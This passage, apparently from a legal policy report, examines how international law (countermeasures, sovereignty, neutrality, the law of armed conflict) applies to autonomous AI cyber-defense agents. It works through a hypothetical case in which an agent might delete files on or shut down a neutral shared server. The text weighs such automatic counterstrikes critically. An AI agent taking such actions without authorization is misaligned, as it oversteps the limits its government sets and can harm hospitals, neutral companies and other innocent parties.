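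The main difficulty is that a state must have committed the original breach. An injured state cannot take countermeasures against members of a criminal gang acting for itself. Costa Rica's national position also sets out a procedure in which the injured state calls on the responsible state to comply, notifies it of the planned countermeasures, and offers to negotiate. In urgent cases a state may skip the notice. France, the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom reject a strict duty to give notice, either because a warning could let the other side prepare or because it could expose a secret capability.

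Chatham House (2024), the London policy institute, argues that the existing rules are flexible enough for cyber operations. But Brazil warns that the speed of cyber operations creates a high risk of escalation, and asks for more discussion of whether countermeasures are lawful at all. Its position is reproduced in the Cyber Law Toolkit, a public database of national views and worked scenarios. Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, takes a middle position. She argues that even an urgent countermeasure requires the victim to call on the other state to stop, so an agent may not be entitled to hit back immediately.

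Necessity (Rule 26) excuses an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest against grave and imminent peril, provided the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of another state. The defender doesn't have to know who is attacking, so necessity seems well suited to an agent that must act quickly. Stroppa partly agrees, but observes that each government decides for itself which interests are essential. France insists that invoking necessity is a political decision to be made case by case.

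| Ground | Facts that must hold | What an agent could establish in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defense | An armed attack is happening or imminent; force is necessary and no greater than needed; on the narrower view, a state is behind it | How fast malware is spreading on its own network, but seldom the full effects elsewhere or the author |
| Countermeasures | A state has broken international law; the victim has called on it to stop and, unless the case is urgent, given notice; the response is proportionate | Where the traffic seems to come from, but not which state is responsible |
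| Necessity | An essential interest faces grave and imminent peril; nothing else will work; other states' essential interests are safe | Whether measures on its own network are working, but not what the response will do to strangers |

Stroppa concludes that current agents cannot make these findings, partly because nobody can encode qualitative judgment in a program. That reason is weaker now, because an agent built on a language model can read an intelligence report and weigh it against other evidence. The stronger reason is that other organizations hold most of the evidence, and better reasoning doesn't give the agent access to it. The hosting company has a record of who paid for the rented machine, though the name may be false. An intelligence agency may know that a certain unit of the enemy's army uses this kind of malware, but may not want to tell a supply brigade.

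A government could do some of the attribution in advance by loading the agent with the signatures of tools it has already attributed to the enemy's army. The agent could then recognize those tools within seconds. But recognizing a tool only shows who has used it before, and attackers copy one another's tools, sometimes to shift the blame.

Stroppa would therefore confine agents to retorsion, which covers unfriendly but lawful acts and requires neither attribution nor a proportionality test. The Tallinn experts give the example of blocking another state's communications on one's own equipment. Option B does something similar, although the law protecting hospitals may still limit it. Confining agents to retorsion is good advice for measures inside the defender's own network. Stroppa also suggests that an agent might break into the adversary's network, do nothing there, and leave the next step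 to the government. It is unsettled whether this would count as retorsion, because states disagree about whether such a break-in violates sovereignty.

### Sovereignty and neutrality

Self-defense, countermeasures and necessity excuse breaches of international law, so a response action that doesn't breach international law doesn't need them. Rule 4 of the manual forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The UK government does not accept that such a rule exists for cyber operations. It regards sovereignty as a general principle that underlies more specific prohibitions, mainly the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs, but forbids nothing further by itself. Colonel Gary Corn, then the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, made a similar argument, and in 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel expressed some sympathy with parts of the British view.

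Most states that have taken a side treat sovereignty as a rule of international law. Schmitt lists France, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Austria and Switzerland among them. Norway called it a primary rule in its 2021 position, which is in the Cyber Law Toolkit. NATO's 2020 cyber doctrine also treats it as a rule, though the United Kingdom entered a reservation. Jensen proposes a compromise in which what sovereignty requires varies by domain, as it already does between land, sea, air and space.

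States that accept the sovereignty rule still disagree about what violates it. France takes the strictest position recorded in the Cyber Law Toolkit, objecting to "any unauthorised penetration" of its systems, and Iran has taken a similar position. Canada's text in the Toolkit allows measures with negligible effects, including some taken to defend against malicious cyber actors. Schmitt finds most support for a threshold of physical damage or permanent loss of function. He adds that an operation also violates sovereignty if it interferes with something only governments do, such as collecting taxes or running elections, even if it damages nothing.

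Stroppa's silent break-in would violate sovereignty under the French view but not under the British one. An engineer could not resolve this disagreement in code, but a government could tell the agent which view to follow. That gets complicated in a coalition, where members may hold different views or have published none. ComplexDiscovery reported that by early 2026, 17 NATO allies had published their own positions on international law in cyberspace, ten more were covered only by a common European Union text, and five had none.

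The law of neutrality adds limits in wartime. Under Rules 150 and 151 of the manual, warring states may not direct hostile cyber operations against neutral infrastructure or carry them out on neutral territory. Rule 152 bars a neutral state from knowingly letting either side use its territory for them. If it fails to stop one side, Rule 153 lets the other take the steps necessary to counter the misuse. The neutral government probably won't know about one rented machine until somebody tells it, so the brigade's government would normally have to ask it for help first.

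### Options C and D in war and in peacetime

The brigade is at war, so its side doesn't need a new claim of self-defense each time it strikes the enemy. If the attacker's tools were on a server in the enemy's capital, the remaining legal questions about option C would concern the target and the harm to civilians.

If the server is in a neutral state, C is a hostile operation on neutral territory, which is unlawful unless that state has failed to stop the misuse. Twenty minutes is very little time for a foreign ministry to receive a request, understand it and refuse. D has the same problem, and it also disables a neutral company's server and cuts off its customers. An agent that took either action on its own would be deciding for its government that a neutral country had failed in its duties.

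Now suppose that the same malware infects the same computers in peacetime, and the server is in an uninvolved third country. The infection is a nuisance, perhaps a serious one, but few governments would call it an armed attack because it has injured nobody and broken no equipment. A countermeasure might be available against the state behind the malware, if anyone can establish which state that is. Under Rule 25, however, it would not excuse a breach of the third country's rights. Necessity would not justify C either if isolating the infected computers would protect the brigade, because C would not be the only way to protect it.

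C may still be lawful because it removes only a few files and leaves the server running, which may not breach any rule. The UK would see no violation of sovereignty, and Canada might well consider the effects negligible, but France would object to the entry itself. Oddly, deleting the attacker's tools is therefore easier to justify in peacetime than in war, when the law of neutrality applies.

D is much harder to justify in peacetime. Taking 60 customers offline is more than a negligible effect, although a server that restarts undamaged would fall below the threshold of permanent loss of function. Legality could also depend on who the customers are. If one of them processes tax returns for the local government, the shutdown might interfere with a governmental function and violate sovereignty for that reason alone. The agent can count the customers but is unlikely to find out from outside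 what they do.

### Is automatic counteraction self-defense?

People who want agents to strike back automatically often compare them with soldiers. They argue that a soldier under fire doesn't call headquarters before shooting back, so software shouldn't have to wait 20 minutes for approval.

A defender doesn't need to claim self-defense for measures inside its own network. Outside it, the claim usually fails because self-defense first requires an armed attack. Stroppa found no case in which a state or international organization had publicly described a cyber operation as serious enough to be one. An agent that treated every intrusion as an armed attack would nearly always be wrong about the law.

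It could easily be wrong about the target too. In the supply network case, the commands seem to come from the hospital. An agent with orders to strike the source of hostile traffic would disable the hospital's router, and perhaps its connection to everything else. If the agent traced the commands one step further, it would reach the rented machine, which might itself have been hijacked without its real customer's knowledge. An attacker who knew about the automatic response could route the commands through whichever organization they wanted the brigade to hit.

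The country that hosts a hijacked machine may not have broken the law either. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 06*, it is controversial whether states have a binding duty to prevent cyber operations from their territory. Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have described preventing them as a voluntary norm. Without a binding duty, the host country's failure to notice the hijacking would give the victim no basis for a countermeasure against that country.

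An honest mistake excuses a state only in some cases. The Tallinn experts thought that a reasonable mistake of fact would excuse force in self-defense, although the International Court of Justice seemed to disagree in a 2003 case. Most of the experts held that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. A minority would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake in countermeasures as well, because they want states to be able to defend themselves. A state is not excused for misunderstanding the threshold for an armed attack.

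Schmitt sides with the majority on countermeasures, and his argument is particularly strong for agents. If the law excused the mistake, a victim such as the hospital would have to bear the loss with no claim to compensation, even though it had no say in whether the brigade would use an agent. Schmitt writes that the less control a government keeps over an operation, the more logical it is for the government to bear that risk.

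Automatic counteraction could be lawful self-defense in a narrow case. Suppose malware is opening the gates of a dam above a town, its commands come from a server that the government has already attributed to the enemy, and the operators have lost control of the gates. The attack is grave and under way, and nothing milder will stop it in time. An agent that cut off the commands would be carrying out a judgment that people had mostly made beforehand. The infection of the brigade's supply computers falls far short of these conditions.

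### Private firms and the 2026 US memorandum

Private firms, like governments, might want to act outside their own networks. They own much of the infrastructure that attackers use, and in 2026 the United States began to define what some of them may do in response. On August 12, President Trump signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a White House memorandum that creates a program for vetted American companies to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The law firm Paul, Weiss connects it with the administration's March 2026 cyber strategy, which promised to "unleash the private sector."

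The program covers surveillance, which means secretly accessing someone's systems to collect information, and effects operations, which can disrupt or destroy systems or data. Options C and D would count as effects operations. One director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must review every proposed operation, and a company needs their written approval and direction before it acts. The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack. A company that finds it has exceeded its approval must stop, limit the consequences and report immediately. The government may also require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

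These are effectively retained rules, because each operation needs approval. An agent working for a participating company could look for targets and draft the proposal, but it could not delete something from a new server minutes after finding it. The company acts under the government's direction and control, so its mistakes would be attributable to the United States under the ordinary rules of state responsibility.

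The memorandum also requires officials to assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly directed by one, unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This makes operations easier to approve, but if the assumption is wrong, a company that set out to disrupt criminals will have disrupted another state's security service.

Even a correct presumption doesn't give a defender legal grounds to act. A state can't take countermeasures against criminals who act for no state, and Schmitt regards law enforcement operations on another country's systems without its consent as a violation of sovereignty. The memorandum requires the program to respect US international obligations but doesn't explain how operations abroad will do so. It leaves the details to operating procedures due within 60 days and to a classified annex.

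The memorandum does not mention AI, but Baldoni (2026) derives a rule for AI-driven attacks from it in *Fighting AI with AI*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. Under this rule, governments should decide in advance when providers may take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control, such as revoking access, isolating resources or suspending a hostile or hijacked agent. Anything beyond those limits, including entering an adversary's or a third country's systems, would require government authorization.

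Baldoni's rule suggests another way to deal with the rented machine. The company that owns the server can suspend one customer's account without breaking into anything, and the other 60 customers would probably never notice. This would achieve the purpose of option C without a hostile operation on neutral territory. The company would have to answer quickly and believe what a foreign army tells it. This is partly why Baldoni wants the United States and its European allies to agree on compatible procedures for containing attacks and sharing information across borders, though a neutral state would have to be willing to take part.

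## Which cyber actions count as attacks, and what they may be aimed at

If the neutral government learns about the rented machine and refuses to act, the law of neutrality no longer stops the brigade's side from acting against the machine, but the law of armed conflict still limits what the brigade may do. The strictest of those limits apply only to attacks, so somebody has to decide whether deleting files or shutting down a server is an attack and, if so, whether the target is lawful. Legal advisers usually start from the Tallinn Manual.

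### The Tallinn Manual and its authority

The first edition of the Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, covered only the most serious cyber operations, those that amount to a use of force, justify self-defense or happen during a war. Nineteen international law experts wrote Tallinn Manual 2.0, published in 2017, which added the everyday incidents below that level. Michael Schmitt directed the project, and the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training center in Estonia that NATO accredits but does not command, led the drafting.

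CCDCOE's page *Tallinn Manual* says the manual expresses only its authors' views, not those of NATO, the center or any state. Legal advisers use it because nothing else covers the subject in as much detail, and governments explain their own positions by agreeing or disagreeing with it. In 2019, for example, France said it disagreed with the manual about what counts as an attack.

CCDCOE invited experts to contribute to version 3.0 of the Tallinn Manual in 2021, with Schmitt again as director. Work was continuing in June 2025, when two scholars had contributed material on settling disputes peacefully, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025). The new edition had not been published by late 2026, so lawyers still cite the 2017 text, although most national positions are newer. Schmitt has also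 written a large share of the commentary on these questions, so several sources that agree with the manual may all be his.

### What makes an operation an attack

Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, an attack is any act of violence against the adversary, even a defensive one. Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 adapts this to computers, defining a cyber attack as an offensive or defensive cyber operation that is reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. An agent's operation can therefore be an attack even if its purpose is defensive.

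Lawyers judge whether a cyber operation is an attack by its results, including indirect ones, because typing a command is not itself violent. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* gives the example of an operation against a power network that cuts off a hospital and kills patients in intensive care. Israel takes a narrow view of attacks but would still include shutting off a military airfield's electricity if this would probably make an aircraft crash.

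Armies at war may attack lawful targets, so classifying an operation as an attack does not make it unlawful. It means the operation must satisfy distinction, proportionality in attack and the detailed precautions. Most of these rules do not apply to an operation that falls short of an attack, though commanders must still take constant care to spare civilians. The United States adds that such an operation must be militarily necessary, and that any destruction of enemy property must be imperatively demanded by the necessities of war.

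Lawyers disagree about whether distinction also covers lesser operations. Article 48 of the treaty requires the parties to direct their "operations" only against military objectives, which sounds broader than "attacks." In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) first write that distinction covers lesser operations, then conclude in a worked example that it does not. If it doesn't, a state may block the broadcasts of an enemy's civilian television station, as long as it does nothing more to the station.

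### Loss of function without physical damage

Most cyber operations cause no visible physical damage, but stop systems from working or cost people money. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, lists the views on whether such effects are enough to make an operation an attack, from narrow to broad, in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). Each view in the table also includes everything that the views above it count as an attack.

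| View | What makes an operation an attack | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Injury, death, or damage to physical objects | Israel, Denmark, Peru; the minimum that all the Tallinn experts accepted |
| Replacement of parts | A failure so serious that someone must replace physical components | Most of the Tallinn experts; Ukraine |
| Loss of function | Disabling a system without damaging it | The International Committee of the Red Cross; France, Germany, Austria, Ireland, Japan, Costa Rica, Colombia, Slovenia; a minority of the Tallinn experts |
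| Data | Corrupting or deleting data, even if every system keeps working | States that treat data as an object |

France has the most detailed test. It counts an operation as an attack if the target can no longer provide its intended service, even temporarily, and the adversary has to do something to restore it, such as repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. Flooding a propaganda website with traffic until nobody can reach it doesn't count. Costa Rica counts ransomware as an attack, although the victim may get the files back. Both Costa Rica and Germany exclude breaking in and only copying data. An engineer could work with the French test, because it is usually possible to tell whether a target needs repair or reinstallation.

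Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that mention attacks in their published positions. They classify 12 as taking a broad view of what counts as an attack, six as taking a narrow view, and six as leaving the matter open. Most governments have published nothing. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states with any position on international law in cyberspace. The classification is debatable. New Zealand counts physical damage as an attack, "including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack." Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss and call it narrow, while the Cyber Law Toolkit groups New Zealand with France and Germany.

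Israel argues that armies have long jammed radios and spread propaganda without anyone treating these as attacks, and it sees no special rule for cyberspace. The Red Cross replies that such a narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law. Ireland points out that, under this reading, an operation could make a civilian power or banking network useless and still escape the main rules protecting civilians. In *Twenty years on* (2020), the Red Cross lawyers Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann go further and would prohibit operations designed solely to disrupt civilians' internet service, whether or not they are attacks.

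Schmitt (2022), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, doubts that states will soon go that far, but he expects them to abandon the physical-damage view as their societies depend more on computers. The count of 12 to 6 supports him, but Ukraine is evidence against him. It has suffered cyber operations throughout its war with Russia, so it has as much reason as any state to want a broad definition. Yet it recently endorsed the replacement-of-parts view, as Colonel Inna Zavorotko explains in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026). A country at war may also value its freedom to disrupt the enemy's systems.

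The United States has not set a threshold for when a cyber operation counts as an attack. In 2016 it listed factors to consider, such as the nature and scope of the effects. Bobenrieth and Watts (2024), in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, find US guidance thin and ambiguous, and worry about who will have to apply it. In a 2017 exercise, a lawyer less than a year out of law school spent three weeks as the only legal adviser to a corps operations center. Bobenrieth and Watts expect such arrangements to become more common as headquarters become smaller and more scattered. Army doctrine adds to the confusion by using the word "attack" in its instructions to forces about enemy data and networks, where it includes jamming and slowing them down.

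### Whether data is an object

Deleting a file causes no physical damage, but it is still an attack if the file counts as an object, because the deletion destroys it. Only 11 states have expressed a view on whether data is an object. Seven say it is, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany. Israel and Denmark say it is not, and two others want more study.

Those who argue that data is not an "object" rely on the word's ordinary meaning of something visible and tangible. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the treaty describes objects this way, and most of the Tallinn experts followed it. Critics reply that the commentators were distinguishing things from aims and had no reason to think about computer files. The Red Cross now regards the question as unresolved, but argues that leaving essential civilian data such as medical records, bank accounts and election lists unprotected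 would create a serious gap. Even Israel and Denmark would treat deletion as an attack if it foreseeably harmed people or physical objects, so wiping a hospital's record of patients' blood types could count as an attack on any of these views.

Biggio and Kastelic consider malware that wipes the control system of a power grid supplying two data centers, one running military simulations and the other storing social security records. If the attacker expects fires in the buildings, the operation is an attack under every view. If the attacker expects only deleted data, it is not an attack under the narrow views, so proportionality does not require the attacker to weigh the lost records. Under the broad views it is an attack, and malware that spreads uncontrollably through both military and civilian data would be unlawfully indiscriminate.

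Treating data as an object can permit more precise attacks, because military data itself then becomes a lawful target. A commander who could get a similar advantage by deleting military simulations stored in a building might have to do that instead of attacking the building.

### The supply network case under each view

The table applies these views to the agent's four options.

| Option | Physical damage or replacement of parts | Loss of function | Data as an object |
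|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Isolate its own infected computers | No attack | No attack | No attack |
| **B.** Block all traffic from the hospital | No attack, unless the block foreseeably injures someone | Same | Same |
| **C.** Delete the attacker's tools | No attack | Probably an attack, because the attacker must reinstall them | Attack |
| **D.** Shut down the shared server | No attack, unless parts fail | Attack, if somebody has to restore it | Attack, if it also destroys data or somebody has to restore the server |

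On the narrow views, option D isn't an attack, so proportionality in attack oddly doesn't protect the 60 strangers it takes offline. On the broad views, even C is an attack, although it removes only a few files, and it must pass every test that a missile strike would. It may well pass, since the attacker's tools are a plausible military target and the other customers would notice nothing.

Option B is hard to classify from network data. The hospital's router keeps working, and only its messages to the brigade fail to arrive. If one of those messages is a request for urgent evacuation, blocking it could foreseeably kill somebody.

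Rules of engagement (ROE) may be stricter than the law, so a government can order its agent to treat anything that disables an outside system or deletes outside data as an attack, without waiting for lawyers to agree or conceding that the law requires this. The agent would have to send more cases to a commander, but it would not have to settle a legal dispute that has divided experts since before 2013. Schmitt proposes a comparable policy, under which states would refrain from operations against civilian infrastructure or data that significantly interfere with essential civilian functions. They would also refrain from operations that fall outside the rules on attacks if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete benefit.

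### What an attack may be aimed at

Where an attack is directed at an object, the object must be a military objective. Article 52 of the treaty sets a test with two parts, which states outside the treaty also accept:

1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

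"Use" refers to what the object is doing now, and "purpose" to what it will do later.

Recent strikes on data centers show how hard the test can be to apply. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and people there lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* found no public evidence on whether any military was using the centers. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify the centers' role in supporting the enemy, but an attacker must establish a building's role before hitting it. An agent that deleted files from a suspicious machine to see whether the malware stopped would make the same mistake, at least where deletion counts as an attack. Later, Milanovic and Schmitt's *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (2026) examined the legal questions raised by Russian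 and Ukrainian attacks on data centers.

The requirement of effective contribution is fairly easy to meet, though the contribution has to be real and not speculative. Definite advantage depends more on the situation, and lawyers disagree about whether it exists when the enemy has backups. The lawyers writing in Just Security think that destroying one copy of military data still gives a definite advantage, only a smaller one. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy, in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), think it might not. The same problem arises with the rented machine if the malware has a list of other servers to contact when it loses the first. Option C would then give the brigade a few extra minutes at most. The agent may be able to check for such a list by examining a copy of the malware on its own network.

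These lawyers also disagree about how to establish an object's purpose, meaning its intended future use. Alcala and Nasu write that a contract for military use can be enough to show what the enemy intends to do with a data center's equipment. The Just Security analysis gives no weight to the contract as such and requires future military use to be almost certain. The difference matters a great deal for software that searches for targets, because almost any server for rent could soon have a military customer. Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that such equipment is a target, and they rely on a commander's good-faith assessment.

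States also disagree about whether objects that only help pay for a war, such as oil exports, are military objectives. The United States is one of the few that say they are. If the attacker in the supply network case turned out to be a criminal gang whose ransoms help fund the enemy's army, the gang's computers might be lawful targets under the US view but not under most others.

### Shared servers and other dual-use systems

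The law of armed conflict classifies every object as either a military objective or civilian, with no separate category for dual-use systems, which serve both military and civilian users. According to Schmitt, the prevailing view is that any military use, however slight, turns the object into a military objective, or at least the parts that cannot easily be separated. Undersea cables carry more than 95% of international data, and on this view a little military traffic is enough to make them military objectives.

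Schmitt would like a minimum level of military use below which an object stays civilian. *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* (Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, 2025) also calls for legal reform, including changes to how proportionality applies to dual-use objects.

Under the prevailing view, one enemy customer out of 61 could make the shared server a military objective. But a virtual machine is easy to separate from its neighbors, and hosting companies sell them on that basis, which is a good argument for treating only the enemy's virtual machine as the target. That argument depends partly on the data dispute, because a virtual machine is itself software. If software can't be an object, the server is the only object that could be the target.

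States also disagree about the civilian parts of a military objective. When an attacker can't divide the objective, the United States and Israel don't count damage to its civilian parts in assessing proportionality. The Red Cross does, and would also require feasible precautions to spare those parts. On the Red Cross view, the duty of precaution favors C over D even before the harm is weighed, because C would stop the same commands with much less disruption.

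### Hospitals

Medical units have special protection. Armed forces must respect and protect them at all times, so interfering with a hospital's work can be unlawful even when it is not an attack. In its position, Japan mentions loss of functionality at medical institutions as a possible violation.

A hospital loses this protection only if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian work, and normally only after it has ignored a warning. In the supply network case, the hospital probably doesn't know that the attacker is using its router. It should get a warning, perhaps first by a phone call to its IT department, and time to fix the problem, even though a lawyer might argue that the router is now in military use. Meanwhile the agent should block only the attacker's messages, if it can tell them from the hospital's own.

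A digital emblem may soon make it easier for software to recognize protected systems. The Red Cross is developing it as an electronic counterpart to the red cross on an ambulance. CCDCOE tested one version in a 2025 exercise, and the project moved toward real-world trials in July 2026. An agent could check for the emblem without revealing that it was checking. But Liivoja cautions that only medical services recognized under the law of armed conflict could display it, which excludes some clinics and many humanitarian organizations. Medical units could also switch it off where it might put them in danger. An agent may therefore stop when it finds the emblem, but it must not assume that it is allowed to attack a system without one.

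### Civilians who take part through AI tools

Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to support one side against another.

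AI tools let people with little technical skill take part, and they make it harder to say when participation ends. Suppose a volunteer tells a commercial AI agent on Monday evening to break into the brigade's supply computers and wreck them, then goes to bed while the agent works until Thursday. Giving the instruction probably meets all three conditions. The volunteer's participation might end at bedtime or on Thursday, and the experts consulted for the Red Cross guidance disagreed about the exact limits of "for such time," the treaty's phrase for how long a civilian loses protection. If the instruction was only to "do something useful for the war effort," the agent chose the target, so it is less clear that the volunteer directly caused the harm.

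Volunteers must also obey the law. ComplexDiscovery describes a Cyber Law Toolkit scenario about a volunteer hacker collective that includes an operation against software that processes document requests. Under the interpretation most published state positions support, that operation is a prohibited attack on a civilian object. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* raises the possibility that data center staff also lose their protection if their work amounts to direct participation in hostilities.

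A cyber defense agent seldom needs to classify the person, because it acts on machines. The volunteer's laptop may become a military objective because of what it is doing, regardless of who owns it. The person's status would matter if the agent passed a location to people who could strike it. Network data alone would be a poor basis for deciding that status, and the law presumes that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

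### What an agent can look up

Some parts of distinction need only a database, while others depend on facts that may have changed since anybody last checked.

| Question | How the agent could answer it | What could make the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system on a protected list? | Lookup | The hospital moved its records to a new server |
| Has a person already validated this target? | Lookup | The hosting company has since rented the machine to someone else |
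| Does our government treat deletion as an attack? | Lookup | The policy changed while the agent was offline |
| Is it military by nature or location? | Mostly lookup | The enemy has abandoned or sold it |
| What is it doing now? | Fresh observation | Encryption or a hijacked machine hides the real user |
| What does the enemy plan to do with it? | Intelligence reports | The enemy changes its plans |
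| Would neutralizing it give a definite advantage? | Judgment about the operation | The enemy has a backup |

Lists work better for forbidding targets than for permitting them. If a hospital is on a protected list by mistake, the agent loses an opportunity, but an outdated list of validated targets could lead it to attack a civilian website. A person who validates a target can reduce this risk by adding an expiry time and naming the feature that made it a target, such as a particular control program. The agent can then check that the feature is still there before it acts.

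### What "doubt" means at 49%

When in doubt, an attacker must presume that an object is civilian. Under the US Defense Department's law of war manual, commanders are to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective. Neither rule sets a numerical threshold for doubt. Just Security describes doubt as a continuum, with the acceptable amount depending on the value of the effect, the chance of achieving it, the degree of uncertainty and the harm to civilians if the identification is wrong.

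Suppose an agent can observe 10,000 outside machines and attackers control 100 of them. The agent's classifier, a program that sorts machines into suspicious and innocent, catches 95% of the machines that attackers control and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- Correct alarms: 95% of 100 = 95
- False alarms: 1% of 9,900 = 99
- Share of flagged machines that attackers control: 95 ÷ (95 + 99) = 49%

More than half of the alarms are false, despite the low error rates, because innocent machines outnumber the attackers' by 99 to one. The 49% chance that a flagged machine belongs to an attacker overstates the chance that it is a lawful target, since some attackers may be ordinary criminals. If the enemy's armed forces control 60 of the 100 attacking machines, and the classifier detects their machines and the criminals' equally well, only 57 of the 194 flagged machines (29%) belong to those forces.

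The contextual approach to "doubt" makes more sense than a fixed threshold. If any doubt at all ruled out an attack, nobody could attack anything. If "doubt" meant less than an even chance, the agent could act at 51% but not at 49%, although the difference across 194 machines is about four innocent ones. A 49% chance is a good reason to look more closely or to set a temporary block on the brigade's own equipment, but it is not enough to justify deleting files on all 194 machines. A soldier's doubt concerns the target in front of him, while a commander who approves this rule can work out beforehand that it will hit 99 innocent machines.

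Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify their targets. A second test with the same error rates would leave about 90 correct alarms and one false alarm, if its errors were independent of the classifier's. Often they wouldn't be, because both tests could easily misclassify the same unusual but harmless program. A person could check the flagged machines instead, but at 20 minutes each this would take about 65 hours.

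Human analysts also make mistakes. An analyst who caught 90% of the attackers' machines and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would raise 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones, a much worse result than the classifier's. It would make little sense to reject the classifier for errors that the analyst replacing it would make more often.

But analysts usually examine a few machines that an investigation has already made suspicious, and rarely search through 10,000. If attackers controlled half of those few, 99% of the machines the same classifier flagged would be under attacker control. Comparing an analyst's record on preselected cases with a classifier's record on all machines would therefore unfairly favor the analyst.

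A fair comparison would give the analysts and the classifier the same machines, information and time limit, with the same proportion of attackers and an enemy trying to fool them. It would count missed attackers and wrongly flagged civilians separately, and let both answer "unsure." It would also test analysts working with the classifier, since that is how many forces would use it. It would have to measure whether mistakes come in clusters, because 20 copies of an agent can make the same mistake on every similar machine within seconds, while 20 analysts will make somewhat different mistakes and may catch each other's. Published error rates for analysts doing this task are scarce, so a government that wants to justify an agent by comparing it with people will probably have to run the test itself.

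## Predicting effects on civilian systems

Even if the classifier correctly identifies the rented machine as belonging to the enemy's army, whoever authorizes an action against it must still predict the action's other effects. To assess proportionality in attack, they must first forecast civilian harm and then judge whether it would be excessive.

### Direct and knock-on effects

The Tallinn experts distinguish direct effects, which follow immediately from an operation, from indirect effects (also called knock-on or reverberating effects), which occur later or elsewhere through intermediate events. If the agent shuts down the shared server (option D), the direct effect is that 60 customers' software stops running. If one of those customers runs an ordering service for pharmacies, the knock-on effects could include a pharmacy running out of insulin and a patient ending up in intensive care.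 The experts also count damage in transit, such as a civilian router that crashes because the attacker's commands pass through it.

The Red Cross holds that an attacker must consider all foreseeable harm, direct and indirect. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, the attacker makes this assessment before the attack, in good faith, from the information reasonably available, and nobody may judge it by hindsight. Whether an operation unexpectedly kills someone or hurts nobody through luck therefore doesn't by itself determine whether it was lawful.

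The CyberPeace Institute (2023) is developing ways to measure harm from cyberattacks. It considers people much more likely to suffer through knock-on disruption to services, institutions and finances than through direct physical effects.

### Which harms count

The legal assessment includes only some foreseeable harms. The treaty rule covers death, injury and damage to civilian objects, so the disputes about lost function and data also apply here.

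| Expected harm | Most of the Tallinn experts | Rival views |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience, irritation, stress, fear | Doesn't count | The CyberPeace Institute measures psychological harm, but not as a legal test |
| Financial loss, minor disruption | Doesn't count by itself | The Red Cross would use it to decide how much weight a damaged object deserves |
| Lost service | Counts if somebody must replace physical parts | Counts whenever a system stops working, for states that treat loss of function as damage |
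| Lost data | Counts only through its effects on people, objects or the working of systems | Counts by itself, for states that treat data as an object |
| Injury, death, physical damage | Counts | Counts |

In *Understanding Cyber Collateral Damage*, Romanosky and Goldman (2017) argue for the broader view that unintended effects on data alone can be collateral damage.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 28* applies these distinctions to a hypothetical case. State A attacks State B's military command system with self-spreading malware. The programmers include a restriction meant to keep it dormant on other systems, but they still see a moderate likelihood that it will escape. If it does, it will ruin one civilian computer console in State B and many in neutral State C. The ruined consoles count as damage because somebody will have to replace them. The financial losses are not damage in themselves, but they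 increase the weight given to each console.

Lawyers disagree about whether the consoles in State C belong in the calculation. Some count only harm in the warring states, partly to avoid suggesting that neutrals must tolerate some civilian damage. Others count foreseeable harm everywhere, and CCDCOE finds more support for this approach. The attack would probably breach the law of neutrality in any case. The choice also matters for option D, because many of the 60 customers are probably in neutral countries.

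### Stuxnet, NotPetya and Viasat

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of them. Stuxnet needed no real-time instructions once inside the plant, so Liivoja and Väljataga classify it as an autonomous cyber capability. It also copied itself widely, and by late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

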